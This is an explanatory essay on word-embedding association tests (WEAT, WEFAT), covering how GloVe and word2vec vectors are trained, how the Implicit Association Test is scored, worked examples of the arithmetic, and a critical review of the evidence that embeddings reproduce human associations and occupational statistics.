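# Word-embedding association tests as evidence that models absorb human associations

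## Word embeddings, the Implicit Association Test and the question they raise

A word embedding, or word vector, is a list of numbers, often 300, that represents a word. A program computes the numbers from a large body of text, called a corpus, by tracking which words appear near which others. In 2016 three researchers at Princeton University and the University of Bath adapted a psychological experiment, the Implicit Association Test (IAT), for word vectors. Psychologists use the IAT to infer how strongly a person links two ideas from how quickly that person sorts words. The vectors showed links that psychologists had already found in people: flowers went with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones, and women's names went with family and men's names with careers.

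Later studies compared word vectors with occupational statistics, text from earlier decades and people's reported attitudes, and often found agreement there too. It is less clear what the agreement shows. A system that learns from human writing may absorb human associations between concepts, or it may reproduce habits of writing that happen to match those associations in the cases researchers have tested.

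### From co-occurrence to vectors

Word vectors rest on the distributional hypothesis, the idea that words used in similar contexts have similar meanings. The linguist John Firth put it as "you shall know a word by the company it keeps". Mark Liberman, also a linguist, sketches the history in Language Log's *The new AI is so lifelike it's prejudiced!* (2016). In the 1960s the computer scientist Gerald Salton represented each document as a list of word counts, so that a program could find similar documents by comparing their lists. Researchers later represented single words the same way, by counting the words that appeared near them.

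Suppose someone counts how often three words appear within a few words of *sweet*, *sting* and *the*. The numbers here are invented.

| | sweet | sting | the |
|---|---|---|---|
| rose | 40 | 10 | 900 |
| daisy | 8 | 2 | 180 |
| wasp | 10 | 40 | 700 |

Each row is a crude word vector. The rows for *rose* and *daisy* have the same proportions although *daisy* is five times rarer, and this would be true even if the two words never appeared in the same sentence. Vectors can therefore pick up similarity between synonyms, which writers tend to use in place of each other and seldom side by side. Raw counts like these have two problems. The counts for *the* are so large that they obscure the informative ones, and a vocabulary of 100,000 words would need 100,000 columns, most of them full of zeros. The two best-known methods, word2vec and GloVe, deal with both problems.

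Google released word2vec in 2013. Its skip-gram version goes through the corpus one word at a time, adjusting each word's vector to better predict the neighbouring words. (The other version, continuous bag-of-words, predicts a word from its neighbours.) The experiments in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) used a window of up to ten words on either side. The program chose the width at random for each word, so it trained on close neighbours more often than distant ones.

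Every word starts with two random vectors, one for its appearances as the central word and one for its appearances as a neighbour. Researchers usually keep the first as the embedding. The larger the inner product of the central word's first vector and the neighbour's second vector (the sum of the products of their matching entries), the higher the probability the model assigns to the pairing. Computing that probability over a whole vocabulary is slow, so Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, introduced negative sampling, which raises the inner product for a real pair and lowers it for a few random pairs. They also skipped many occurrences of very frequent words such as *the*, which sped up training and gave more regular vectors. Since *rose* and *daisy* both need a large inner product with *sweet*, training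 pushes their vectors in the same direction. *An Analysis on the Learning Rules of the Skip-Gram Model* (2020) attributes the method's success partly to the way words with similar contexts converge.

GloVe, released at Stanford University in 2014, starts from the full table of counts. For a word *i* and a neighbour *j* that appear together X times, it looks for vectors w and c and constants a and b such that

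w(i) · c(j) + a(i) + b(j) ≈ log X(i, j)

and it gives less weight to rare pairs, whose counts are noisy. The constants absorb how common each word is overall, which takes care of *the*. The logarithm turns ratios of counts into differences between vectors, and the ratios carry much of the meaning. In a corpus of six billion words, *solid* was about nine times as likely to appear near *ice* as near *steam*, *gas* was about twelve times as likely to appear near *steam*, and *water* hardly separated them.

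Compression to 300 numbers preserves the general pattern of which words appear near each word. It loses word order, as Mikolov and his co-authors acknowledged, and any record of who wrote a sentence and whether the writer meant it, denied it or was joking. Word2vec and GloVe produce static embeddings, one vector per word, so the *fly* on the wall and the *fly* in "fly home" get the same numbers. Later, contextual embeddings gave a word a different vector in each sentence.

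Researchers usually compare two words by their cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. It equals the inner product of the vectors divided by the product of their lengths. With only the *sweet* and *sting* columns of the table, *rose* is (40, 10) and *wasp* is (10, 40), and both have length √1700. Their cosine is (40 × 10 + 10 × 40) / 1700, or about 0.47, an angle of about 62 degrees. *Daisy*, at (8, 2), lies on the same line from the origin as *rose*, so their cosine is 1. If the *the* column were included, the cosine of *rose* and *wasp* would be above 0.99.

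Trained vectors can have negative entries, so cosines run from −1 to 1. In *Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases*, an introduction for social psychologists, Durrheim, Schuld and colleagues (2022) interpret −1 as opposite meaning and 1 as identical meaning. This is a little too simple, since they also point out that words for men and words for women lie close together because people use them in much the same way. We can therefore learn little about an association from a single cosine, so the tests on embeddings compare cosines with one another.

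### One session of the Implicit Association Test

Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz (1998) introduced the Implicit Association Test (IAT) in *Measuring Individual Differences in Implicit Cognition* with a thought experiment. Saying "hello" to male faces and names and "goodbye" to female faces and names is easy. If the rule were reversed for names but not for faces, most people would slow down or make mistakes, because they already associate the faces and names of each sex with each other. The IAT measures how much people slow down in mismatched tasks like this one.

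In their first experiment 32 psychology students at the University of Washington sat at a computer with one finger on a left key and one on a right key. Words appeared one at a time: names of flowers, names of insects, pleasant words such as *happy* and *peace*, unpleasant ones such as *rotten* and *crash*. A typical session went like this:

1. Sort flower names to the left and insect names to the right.
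2. Sort pleasant words to the left and unpleasant words to the right.
3. Do both at once. Flowers and pleasant words share the left key, insects and unpleasant words the right, and the two kinds of item alternate.
4. Return to names alone with the sides swapped, so that insects go left and flowers right.
5. Do both at once again. Insects now share a key with pleasant words, and flowers with unpleasant ones.

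Each block had 50 trials, and after a wrong key press the word "error" appeared for 300 milliseconds. Half of the students did the awkward pairing first, as a precaution against order effects. The order of the pairings turned out to be the only feature of the procedure that substantially affected the results. The students also rated flowers and insects on paper, using a drawing of a thermometer and scales such as beautiful to ugly. Those ratings measure explicit attitudes, the ones people report when asked. The test is called "implicit" because nobody asks the students during the sorting how they feel about insects.

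The standard version now has seven blocks, because each combined task is split into a short block and then a longer one. *The individual-level precision of implicit measures* used blocks of 20, 20, 20, 40, 20, 20 and 40 trials.

The score comes from the difference in speed between the two combined tasks. In 1998 the experimenters dropped the first two trials of each block, counted any response faster than 300 milliseconds as 300 and any slower than 3,000 as 3,000, and took logarithms before comparing averages. For flowers and insects the effect size was 1.35, meaning that the average difference between the pairings was 1.35 standard deviations; by convention 0.8 is large. Greenwald, Nosek and Banaji (2003), in *Understanding and Using the Implicit Association Test*, compared scoring rules on large internet data sets. They wanted a score that agreed better with what people reported about themselves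 and depended less on how fast a person responds in general. Their measure, D, divides a person's difference in average time by the standard deviation of that person's response times. Someone who averages 700 milliseconds when flowers are paired with pleasant words and 900 when insects are, with a standard deviation of 250, gets a D of 0.8.

A single IAT score is a rough measure of an individual. In *Best research practices for using the Implicit Association Test*, Greenwald, Brendl and colleagues (2021) report an average correlation of 0.50 between people's first and second scores. They consider that too low to diagnose an individual but adequate for comparing group averages. Psychologists also disagree about what the test measures, and that disagreement affects any comparison between its results and word vectors.

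### Putting the test to text

Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, replaced reaction time with cosine similarity. They looked up the words from the psychologists' own lists in GloVe vectors trained on web text and checked whether flowers lay closer to pleasant words than insects did. They stated their assumption that cosine similarity can stand in for reaction time, reasoning that a faster response implies that two ideas are closer in meaning.

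This work was as much a study of language and culture as of machine prejudice, though the draft opens with concerns about machine prejudice and people often remember it for that. On her blog, Joanna Bryson placed it in the tradition of the distributional hypothesis, which holds that a word's meaning is no more or less than how people use it. Liberman thought that Zellig Harris, a founder of that tradition, would not have been surprised, since one of Harris's motives was to find the latent political content of texts by objective means. The draft also proposed that researchers in the human sciences rule out the possibility that people pick up prejudice simply by learning their language before they turn to more complicated explanations.

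The word "bias" caused some confusion. Arvind Narayanan announced the draft in *Language necessarily contains human biases*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. He explained that he meant "bias" in a morally neutral sense, which covers a liking for flowers as well as racial prejudice. The computer scientist Hal Daumé III objected that "male" is not part of what "doctor" means, however strongly the two correlate. Bryson answered that a term's meaning is the set of expectations people have for its use. On that view, the association is part of the meaning by definition, and the experiments cannot settle whether the definition is a good one.

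The version published in *Science* the next year, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017), is more careful than the draft, and Bryson called it better and more accurate. The new title drops "necessarily" and changes "human" to "human-like". Both changes are improvements, because tests on existing corpora can show that a bias is present but hardly that it must be, and they measure resemblance to human bias.

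### Three claims that need separate evidence

Discussions of these results tend to conflate three claims: text contains traces of human associations, vectors trained on the text encode those traces, and the encoded associations match the ones in people's minds.

The least controversial of these claims is that text contains traces of the society that produced it. Durrheim and colleagues trained vectors on South African newspaper articles and listed the twenty nearest neighbours of *foreigners*. The list included words about violence, xenophobia, citizenship and legality, but not *travel* or *food*. These associations reflect something about South African society, though not necessarily the opinions of the journalists, who may have been reporting attacks on foreigners with disapproval. Similarly, one reader of Narayanan's post argued that an article ranting against the association between men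 and programmers probably strengthens it in the vectors.

Whether the vectors encode the traces depends on what training keeps. Another reader suspected circularity, since researchers who build a space in which similar words lie close together might have introduced the prejudice themselves. The reply was that the algorithm has no built-in notion of similar meaning and uses only which words occur in similar contexts. That seems right, and Liberman likewise described the program as using only information about how words co-occur in a large sample of web text. As Narayanan wrote, a positive result therefore supports two claims: the vectors encode the association, and the text must have supplied it. A negative result would be harder to interpret, because the association could be missing from the text or lost in the compression.

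The claim that word vectors match people's minds is much larger. The IAT gives each person a score, whereas the vectors give one figure for everyone who wrote the corpus. Those writers don't represent any particular population, and Caliskan-Islam and colleagues suspected that they were disproportionately American. They likened their test to an IAT averaged over a population, except that their test cannot show how much people in that population vary.

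### What each kind of agreement would show

The weakest form of agreement between people and word vectors is agreement in direction. For example, in both, flowers are more closely associated with pleasant words than insects are. Two unrelated measures would agree on one such comparison half of the time, and on ten independent comparisons about once in a thousand, so a long run of matches is very unlikely to be luck. But a rough sorting of words into pleasant and unpleasant could reproduce many of the matches, because the researchers began with associations that psychologists already knew to be strong. The choice of words also matters. Reusing the psychologists' lists kept the researchers from tuning their own, but a commenter on Liberman's post complained that the flowers included no thistles and the insects no butterflies.

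Caliskan-Islam and her co-authors warned that effect sizes in people and in word vectors cannot be compared directly, because they describe different kinds of variation. For flowers and insects, the effect size was 1.35 in people, describing variation in response times among 32 students, and 1.50 in vectors, describing variation among words. The similar figures are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that the associations are equally strong.

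Testing whether vectors and people agree on the strength of associations requires many topics. If researchers measure people's average associations for fifty or a hundred pairs of concepts, and the pairs with the largest scores in people also have the largest scores in vectors, then the vectors carry graded information about what people associate with what. Because of noise, the correlation between the two measures cannot, on average, exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. Single IAT scores with a reliability of 0.50 would correlate at only about 0.71 with even a perfect second measure. Averages over many people are far more reliable, so a weak correlation with them would count more heavily against the vectors. The evidence is stronger when it is specific, for instance when text from one country or decade fits the attitudes of that country or decade better than those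 of others.

Even a high and specific correlation does not show what caused it. Most nurses are women, so people associate nurses with women and also write about nurses as "she". Text and minds would therefore agree even if neither influenced the other. Testing a causal claim requires changing one thing and measuring the effect on another, and there are two claims to test. The first is that associations in text produce associations in vectors, which researchers can test by altering a corpus and retraining the model. The second is that associations in text produce associations in people, as Narayanan's suggestion about the transmission of prejudice requires. To test this, researchers must vary how often readers see a pair of words together and then measure the readers' associations, because retraining a model shows only the effect on vectors.

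## Replications of laboratory association tests on word vectors

Caliskan and colleagues adapted the IAT to text and called their version the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). Six years after it appeared in *Science*, Bhatia and Walasek (2023) still described it as the dominant approach to predicting implicit attitudes from language. The test is short enough to work through by hand, and doing so makes its results much easier to judge.

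### The arithmetic of the test

A WEAT needs four lists of words. Two contain target words, the things to compare, such as flowers (X) and insects (Y). The other two contain attribute words, the qualities that people may link to the targets, such as pleasant words (A) and unpleasant words (B). Each target word w gets an association score, which is its mean cosine similarity to the pleasant words minus its mean cosine similarity to the unpleasant ones:

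s(w) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

A positive score means that the word lies nearer the pleasant list. The test statistic adds up the scores of the flowers and subtracts the scores of the insects:

S(X, Y) = sum of s(x) over X − sum of s(y) over Y

The effect size uses means instead of sums, and divides by the standard deviation of the scores of all the target words, flowers and insects together:

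d = (mean of s(x) over X − mean of s(y) over Y) / standard deviation of s over X and Y combined

Suppose there are only four target words, with invented scores of 0.20 for *rose*, 0.16 for *daisy*, −0.04 for *wasp* and −0.08 for *flea*. The flowers average 0.18 and the insects −0.06, a difference of 0.24. The standard deviation of the four scores is 0.122, so d is 0.24 / 0.122, or 1.97. (The version of the standard deviation that statisticians use for samples, which divides by three here instead of four, would give 1.71. With lists of realistic length the choice makes little difference.)

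The effect size cannot exceed 2, because the standard deviation includes the gap between the two groups. If every flower had one score and every insect another, the standard deviation would be exactly half the gap, giving an effect size of 2. The example comes close to that limit because *rose* and *daisy* have nearly the same score as each other, and *wasp* and *flea* have nearly the same score as each other.

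To find out whether such a gap could be an accident, the researchers use a permutation test. They pool the target words, divide them into two equal groups in other ways and recompute the test statistic each time. Four words allow six divisions:

| First group | Second group | Test statistic |
|---|---|---|
| rose, daisy | wasp, flea | 0.48 |
| rose, wasp | daisy, flea | 0.08 |
| rose, flea | daisy, wasp | 0.00 |
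| daisy, wasp | rose, flea | 0.00 |
| daisy, flea | rose, wasp | −0.08 |
| wasp, flea | rose, daisy | −0.48 |

The p-value is the share of divisions that give a larger statistic than the real one. No division in the table exceeds the real statistic of 0.48, so the published formula gives a p-value of zero, but there were only six divisions. If the count includes the real division, the smallest p-value that four words can produce is 1/6, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

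Two lists of eight words can be pooled and divided into equal halves in 12,870 ways, and two lists of 25 words in more than 100 trillion, so for long lists programs try a random sample of the divisions. *Evaluating Bias In Dutch Word Embeddings* (2020) used 100,000 random divisions. Smaller samples make the p-value vary more from run to run. R-universe's *Replication Replication*, a guide to a software package that reruns the published tests, uses 1,000. It runs one test twice and gets the same effect size both times, but p-values of 0.004 and 0.001.

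The published descriptions of this procedure contradict themselves. In the 2016 draft, Caliskan and colleagues described a random permutation of the attribute words, but their formula divides up the pooled target words. The manuscript of the *Science* paper has the same mismatch. The formula seems to be the version used, since the Dutch study also shuffled the targets. Shuffling the targets tests whether these flowers and these insects differ more than two random mixtures of them would, with the pleasant and unpleasant words held fixed. It does not test whether a different list of pleasant words would produce the same result.

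The permutation test can also give misleadingly small p-values. It treats the fifty target words as independent observations, but vectors for flowers lie close together because writers use flower names in similar sentences. Whatever moves one flower towards the pleasant words will move most of the others too. The 25 flowers therefore provide fewer than 25 independent observations, and a quirk they share could produce a very significant result.

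### Ten tests on web text

For their main analysis, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan used GloVe vectors that the method's developers had already trained on the Common Crawl, a very large scrape of the web. The corpus contained 840 billion tokens (roughly, words), of which 2.2 million were distinct. Using existing vectors left the researchers fewer choices that could have skewed the results. The size of the corpus also mattered because some of the names they needed are uncommon.

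Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan took the target and attribute words from the psychology papers. They chose IATs that used lists of words instead of pictures and that studied attitudes general to society rather than those of a subpopulation. The *Science* paper included eight IATs and two further tests, which used names from a field experiment on hiring and had no IAT for comparison.

The table gives the figures from the *Science* version. They match the 2016 draft wherever both report an effect size, but the draft did not include the last two rows. The "cosine gap" column is the difference between the mean scores of the two target lists in GloVe, which is the numerator of the effect size. It equals the test statistic in the R-universe guide divided by the number of words in each list. The guide's effect sizes match all ten published ones to two decimal places, so the paper's arithmetic is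 sound, but this doesn't show whether the results hold for other words.

| Targets | Attributes | Words per target list | People | Effect size in people | Effect size, GloVe | Cosine gap, GloVe | Effect size, word2vec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects | Pleasant, unpleasant | 25 | 32 | 1.35 | 1.50 | 0.090 | 1.54 |
| Musical instruments, weapons | Pleasant, unpleasant | 25 | 32 | 1.66 | 1.53 | 0.092 | 1.63 |
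| European American, African American names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 32 | 26 | 1.17 | 1.41 | 0.051 | 0.58 |
| The same, names from the hiring study | Pleasant, unpleasant (long lists) | 16 | – | – | 1.50 | 0.045 | 1.24 |
| The same, names from the hiring study | Pleasant, unpleasant (short lists) | 16 | – | – | 1.28 | 0.057 | 0.72 |
| Male, female names | Career, family | 8 | 39,000 | 0.72 | 1.81 | 0.158 | 1.89 |
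| Mathematics, arts | Male, female terms | 8 | 28,000 | 0.82 | 1.06 | 0.025 | 0.97 |
| Science, arts | Male, female terms | 8 | 91 | 1.47 | 1.24 | 0.043 | 1.24 |
| Mental, physical disease | Temporary, permanent | 6 | 135 | 1.01 | 1.38 | 0.084 | 1.30 |
| Young, old people's names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 8 | 43,000 | 1.42 | 1.21 | 0.048 | −0.08 |

All eight IAT results appeared in GloVe in the same direction as in people, with effect sizes above 1. This is striking because GloVe had only the positions of words in text to learn from. The results were also surprisingly robust to ambiguous words. The insects include *fly* and *cricket*, the weapons include *club* and *tank*, and the flowers include *rose* and *iris*, all of which have other common uses. The researchers used lists instead of single pairs of words because one ambiguous word has little effect among 25.

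The word lists, however, affect what the agreement between vectors and people means. The unpleasant words in the weapons test include *murder*, *assault*, *death* and *kill*. Weapons would appear near those words in any accurate text about weapons, whatever the writers felt about them. A similar overlap may help people to sort weapons with unpleasant words, in which case the vectors and the people agree because both reflect what weapons do. The disease test has the same weakness. Both people and vectors link mental illness more with temporary things and physical illness more with permanent ones. But the list of permanent words includes *chronic*, and the list of physical diseases includes *illness* and *disease*, which often appear next to *chronic* in medical writing.

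### Names

The result for names attracted the most attention. In the 1998 experiment, 26 people sorted words and names faster when European American names were paired with pleasant words and African American names with unpleasant ones than when the pairings were reversed. The original lists had fifty names for each group. Eighteen of the African American names were too rare in the Common Crawl to use, so the researchers dropped them and eighteen randomly chosen European American names. In the word vectors, the remaining 32 names in each group gave an effect size of 1.41.

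The hiring comparison used names from a field experiment by the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, who sent nearly 5,000 résumés in reply to 1,300 job advertisements and varied only the name at the top. Applicants with European American names were 50 per cent more likely to be offered an interview than those with African American names. Bertrand and Mullainathan later argued that implicit bias helped to explain this. In the word vectors, the European American names were also more strongly associated with pleasant words. The effect size was 1.50 with the 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant words from 1998 and 1.28 with a newer list of eight of each.

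The 2016 draft by Caliskan and colleagues overstates its result when it says that biases latent in language can replicate a known case of prejudiced decision-making. The test measured how close some names lie to some pleasant words and did not involve any employer's decisions. The two findings are consistent, and employers may reasonably be hypothesized to absorb associations from what they read, but the vectors contain no information about how an association affects a recruiter's decision to call an applicant.

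*Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) repeated the test on names with much longer attribute lists from LIWC, a dictionary researchers use to count words in categories such as emotion. European American names were again more closely associated with pleasant words than African American names were. The study found no clear difference between male and female names in their association with positive and negative emotions. This null result is useful because it shows that the test does not find a difference between every pair of name lists.

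It is harder to rule out that the names test picks up something other than pleasantness. Two features of the material are worrying:

- The unpleasant list used for names includes *jail*, *poverty*, *murder* and *assault*. If newspapers name African Americans more often in crime reports, their names will move towards that list even if no writer expresses dislike. The neighbours of *foreigners* in the South African newspapers raised the same difficulty.
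- African American names are rarer than European American ones, as the eighteen deletions show. *Regional Negative Bias in Word Embeddings Predicts Racial Animus* (2022) found that WEAT scores for race track measures of racial animus from region to region, and then that the frequency of Black names relative to White names in the underlying text explains every one of these correlations.

Given the regional finding, a researcher who wants to read a WEAT score as a measure of attitudes has to show that rarity is not responsible for it. The *Science* paper's only precaution was to remove the rarest names. The finding does not prove that frequency produced the effect size of 1.41 in the Common Crawl, where the comparison is between names within a single corpus.

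In a blog post, Bryson (2017) suspected that people associate the names of whichever group dominates a culture with pleasant things, which would explain the names result without relying on prejudice or fact. She noted that people taking the IAT pair *good* with their right hand and *bad* with their left much more easily than the reverse, although for centuries hardly anyone in Europe has believed that the left side of the body is bad. She added that African Americans show the same implicit bias on names as European Americans, whereas the draft had described theirs as weaker. If her explanation is right, the vectors would reflect something about status and still match the IAT.

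### The same tests on news text

Caliskan and her co-authors repeated every test on word2vec vectors trained on about 100 billion words of Google News. The results for flowers, instruments and gender hardly changed, but the effect for European American and African American names from the 1998 experiment fell from 1.41 to 0.58, and the effect for young and old names disappeared (−0.08, p = 0.57).

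The researchers attributed the failure on young and old names to the small number of names and their low frequency in the smaller corpus. This is plausible, since names such as *Mortimer* and *Gertrude* probably appear rarely in the news. By the convention they cite, where 0.8 is large and 0.5 medium, the effect sizes of 0.58 and 0.72 for race and names are medium, although the researchers described the effects in every test except the one on young and old names as large. Their statement that they replicated every association they tested holds for GloVe. The two results that did not replicate cleanly both involve people's names, whose vectors are based on the least text.

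The comparison is also hard to interpret because the corpus changed from the web to news and the training method from GloVe to word2vec, so the drop on names could come from either. The *Science* paper cites pilot work that offers some evidence on the method. In experiments on free associations (the first word that comes to mind when one hears another), raw counts of which words occur together gave much weaker results than word vectors did. Caliskan and colleagues took this to mean that compressing the counts amplifies the signal. That helps explain why vectors made the comparison with the IAT practical, but it also means that the strength of an association in vectors depends partly on the compression.

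### Why the two effect sizes measure different things

In the laboratory, the effect size grows when people differ little from one another and when the timing is precise. The sample in a WEAT consists of words instead of people, so its effect size depends on which target words the researcher listed. Replacing the 25 insects with 25 kinds of wasp would probably increase the effect size, even with the same corpus.

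A small p-value in people also suggests that another group of students would show the same effect, while in vectors it means that few random divisions of the same fixed list of words would produce an effect as large. The human result on the career and family test is very precise because 39,000 people took it online, whereas the vector result is based on sixteen names.

The WEAT effect size is further distorted because it cannot exceed 2. The usual effect size has no upper limit because it divides by the spread within each group. Converted to that scale, a WEAT effect size of 0.5 stays at about 0.5, but 1.50 becomes about 2.3, 1.81 becomes more than 4, and the 1.97 in the example with four words becomes 12. The cut-offs for small, medium and large therefore work tolerably for small effects but are of little use for the strong ones that fill the table.

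The effect size also does not show how big the gap between the lists is. In GloVe, flowers and insects have the same effect size as the names from the hiring study, 1.50, but the gap in cosine similarity is 0.090 for flowers and insects and 0.045 for the names. The effect sizes match because the names vary less. Mathematics and the arts have an effect size of 1.06, large by the usual standard, with a gap of 0.025. These gaps are small on a scale from −1 to 1, but it is unclear what a difference of 0.025 means, because cosine similarities in word vectors have no natural unit.

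The effect size does not even show the sign of the individual associations. Adding 0.30 to all four scores in the worked example puts *wasp* and *flea* closer to the pleasant words than to the unpleasant ones but leaves the effect size at 1.97. *ML-EAT* (2024) starts from the problem that two WEATs with the same sign and similarly large effect sizes can rest on quite different associations, which a single d cannot distinguish. Bryson made a similar point about the IAT, whose main ambiguity the WEAT shares. The IAT's result describes all four categories together, so it cannot be reduced to a finding that flowers are more pleasant than insects, although people often describe it that way.

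Across the eight IATs in the table, the rank correlation between human and GloVe effect sizes is −0.02, so tests with stronger effects in people do not tend to have stronger effects in the vectors. The career and family test has the smallest effect in people and the largest in vectors. This is weak evidence against the idea that vectors absorb human associations, because there are only eight tests, the human effects all lie between 0.72 and 1.66, and some come from laboratories while others come from a website. But it does mean that the *Science* paper supports agreement only in the direction of effects, not in their relative size. Bhatia and Walasek made the broader complaint in 2023 that little research had examined how accurately biases in language predict implicit attitudes.

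### Were the tests bound to succeed?

People show a clear effect on every IAT in the table. This follows from the selection rule, since psychologists publish word lists for experiments that work. The draft defended the selection against the charge of cherry-picking, and the rule for choosing IATs was stated and reasonable. But the table cannot show how often vectors contain associations that people lack, because the researchers never tested a pair of categories on which people are neutral. The researchers also suggested in *Science* that language might reflect all implicit human biases. Eight successes with well-known effects are consistent with that possibility but don't make it likely.

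The rule also excluded what would have been the most informative test. The 1998 paper had compared Korean Americans and Japanese Americans, and each group found the other's names easier to pair with unpleasant words. A text version should therefore give opposite results for text written by the two groups. A general tendency of vectors to separate word lists would not predict that reversal. Bryson explained that the team could not run the test because they could not tell which parts of the web Korean Americans or Japanese Americans had written.

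One way round the problem of selection is to take the choice away from the researcher. Swinger, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2019), in *What are the biases in my word embedding?*, wrote an algorithm that searches an embedding for associations with people's names and then asked people whether they recognised what it had found. The algorithm receives the vectors and a list of American first names from Social Security records, and nothing about race, sex or any psychological theory. It works as follows:

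1. It removes names such as *May* and *Virginia*, whose vectors mostly reflect other uses of the word.
2. It sorts the remaining names into twelve clusters according to how close their vectors lie.
3. It sorts the 30,000 most frequent lower-case words into 64 clusters, which turn out to be topics such as food, jobs and sport.
4. Within each topic, it picks for each group of names the three words that lean most towards that group in comparison with the others.
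5. It checks each choice against chance.

The check in the final step avoids the weakness of the ordinary permutation test. The algorithm applies a random rotation to all the word vectors and leaves the name vectors unchanged. The rotation preserves the similarities among the words, so food words still cluster with food words, but it destroys any real alignment between words and names. The algorithm repeats the rotation and the whole search 10,000 times and counts how often the best three words score as well as the original ones. Because every repetition includes the search for extreme words, the p-value accounts for that search. A further correction limits false discoveries to about five per cent of the associations reported.

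The name clusters differed by sex, age and ethnicity, although the algorithm had no data on these. One cluster in the word2vec vectors was 70 per cent Hispanic. The food words associated with it were *tortillas*, *salsa* and *tequila*, and other associated terms included *illegal immigrant* and *drug trafficking*. A cluster of mostly older women's names was associated with *registered nurse*, *homemaker* and *chairwoman*. Of the 768 possible associations between twelve groups and 64 topics, Swinger and colleagues found 235 significant ones in word2vec, 160 in fastText (a related method, trained on 600 billion words of web text) and 442 in GloVe.

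They then recruited workers in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Many people did not know the names, so the workers first had to sort 36 of them into the right groups, and only the 37 per cent who placed more than half correctly continued. For the twelve highest-ranked topics in each embedding, at least 18 workers matched sets of three words with groups of names. The researchers asked them which group a stereotype would link with the words, not what they themselves believed. They avoided asking whether a given pairing was a stereotype, because people can find a reason for almost any pairing. For example, they remarked that the colour red could seem to fit any group after the fact.

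On average the workers had about eight groups to choose from, so a random guess would be right about one time in eight. The group that most workers chose matched the algorithm's 65 per cent of the time. The figure was 80 per cent for fastText, 72 per cent for word2vec and 48 per cent for GloVe.

This answers much of the worry about selection, because the algorithm did not start from effects that psychologists had already found, and in two of the three embeddings people recognised most of the associations it found. The associations also hold between words other than names. In word2vec, *hostess* is closer to *volleyball* than to *cornerback*, and *cab driver* is closer to *cornerback*, as one would expect if words associated with the same names were also associated with each other. Swinger and colleagues found this pattern in 97 to 99 per cent of the combinations they checked, so the associations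 are unlikely to be an accident of the name vectors.

The study still measures something slightly different from the IAT. Workers earned a bonus for agreeing with one another and had to say what society thinks, so their answers show knowledge of stereotypes, which a person can have without sharing them. Much of this is also ordinary knowledge about the world. The algorithm linked Israeli names with *kosher*, *hummus* and *bagel*, and South Asian names with *rupees*, which an American could get right with some familiarity with geography and food. The algorithm can also only find associations for groups whose names form a distinct cluster. It found a cluster of Asian American names only when the researchers switched from first names to surnames.

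Swinger and colleagues started from associations in the vectors and checked whether people recognised them, whereas the WEAT starts from associations in people and checks the vectors for them. A corpus could pass both tests and still lack many associations that people have, because the *Science* paper used few IATs and the algorithm finds only associations that are already in the vectors. The low figure for GloVe is also awkward because every test in the *Science* paper succeeded with GloVe vectors trained on web text. In about half of the GloVe cases, the group that workers chose most often was not the algorithm's. The study cannot determine whether the vectors held associations that people do not have or the workers misjudged groups that they knew only from five names.

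## Comparisons with occupational and name statistics

Official statistics are a firmer benchmark than crowd workers' judgements, because a labour survey's count of female nurses doesn't depend on what people think about nurses. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues used such figures in a variant of their test, the Word Embedding Factual Association Test (WEFAT). WEFAT scores each of fifty words separately, so it can show whether the associations in word vectors match the statistics in strength as well as direction.

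### A score for every word

A WEFAT has one list of target words, such as occupations, and two lists of attribute words. For occupations the attributes were eight female terms (*woman*, *she*, *sister* and so on) and eight male ones. The score of an occupation w is

s(w) = (mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B) / standard deviation of cos(w, x) over A and B combined

The numerator is the association score from the WEAT. The denominator is the spread of this one word's similarities to the sixteen attribute words, whereas the WEAT divides by the spread of scores among the targets.

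In an invented example with two female and two male terms, *nurse* has cosines of 0.40 and 0.36 with the female terms and 0.24 and 0.20 with the male ones. The gap between the two averages is 0.16, and dividing it by the standard deviation of the four cosines, 0.082, gives a score of 1.94. *Engineer* has cosines of 0.10 and 0.14 with the female terms and 0.16 and 0.20 with the male ones, so its gap is −0.06, its standard deviation 0.036 and its score −1.66. The gap for *engineer* is less than half as large, but its score is nearly as strong because its four cosines lie close together. The score therefore depends more on how cleanly a word's similarities to female and male terms separate than on the size of the gap. When the two lists have equal length, the score always lies between −2 and 2.

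The researchers then pair each score with a real-world statistic, such as the percentage of workers in the occupation who are women, and fit a straight line that predicts the statistic from the score. The correlation r describes how tightly the points follow the line. Its square, r², is the share of the variation in the statistic that the line accounts for.

### Fifty occupations and fifty names

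Caliskan-Islam and colleagues compared the percentage of women in each occupation, taken from 2015 US Bureau of Labor Statistics data, with the occupation's gender association in GloVe vectors trained on the Common Crawl. The correlation was 0.90, so a linear fit accounted for 81 per cent of the variation. Scores for the same occupations from word2vec vectors trained on Google News correlated at 0.88 with the GloVe scores. The researchers also used Google Translate to translate the fifty job titles from Turkish, which has one pronoun for *he* and *she*. The English output had *he* for most of them and *she* for about a quarter, and the vector scores predicted the pronoun almost perfectly.

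Many job titles in the labour statistics have several words, but each vector represents a single word. The researchers therefore shortened titles such as *chemical engineer* to *engineer*, which covers a wider group, and dropped titles that they could not shorten this way. This probably matters little for *engineer*, since its vector also averages over every kind of engineer that people write about. It works less well for *worker*, *specialist* and *officer*, which are also on the list and could refer to almost anyone. The draft calls the final fifty occupations the most relevant but doesn't explain how the researchers judged relevance. The fifty include some of the jobs with the most uneven gender split, such as *plumber* and *electrician* for men and *hygienist* and *receptionist* for women, and a list with many extreme cases tends to produce a high correlation.

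The second test used first names given to both men and women, such as *Casey*, *Leslie* and *Jordan*. The researchers used the 1990 census to group names into ten-point bands by the percentage of people with each name who were women, and took the most popular names in each band. They found a correlation of 0.84, and suspected that this was lower than the correlation for occupations because the census data was old.

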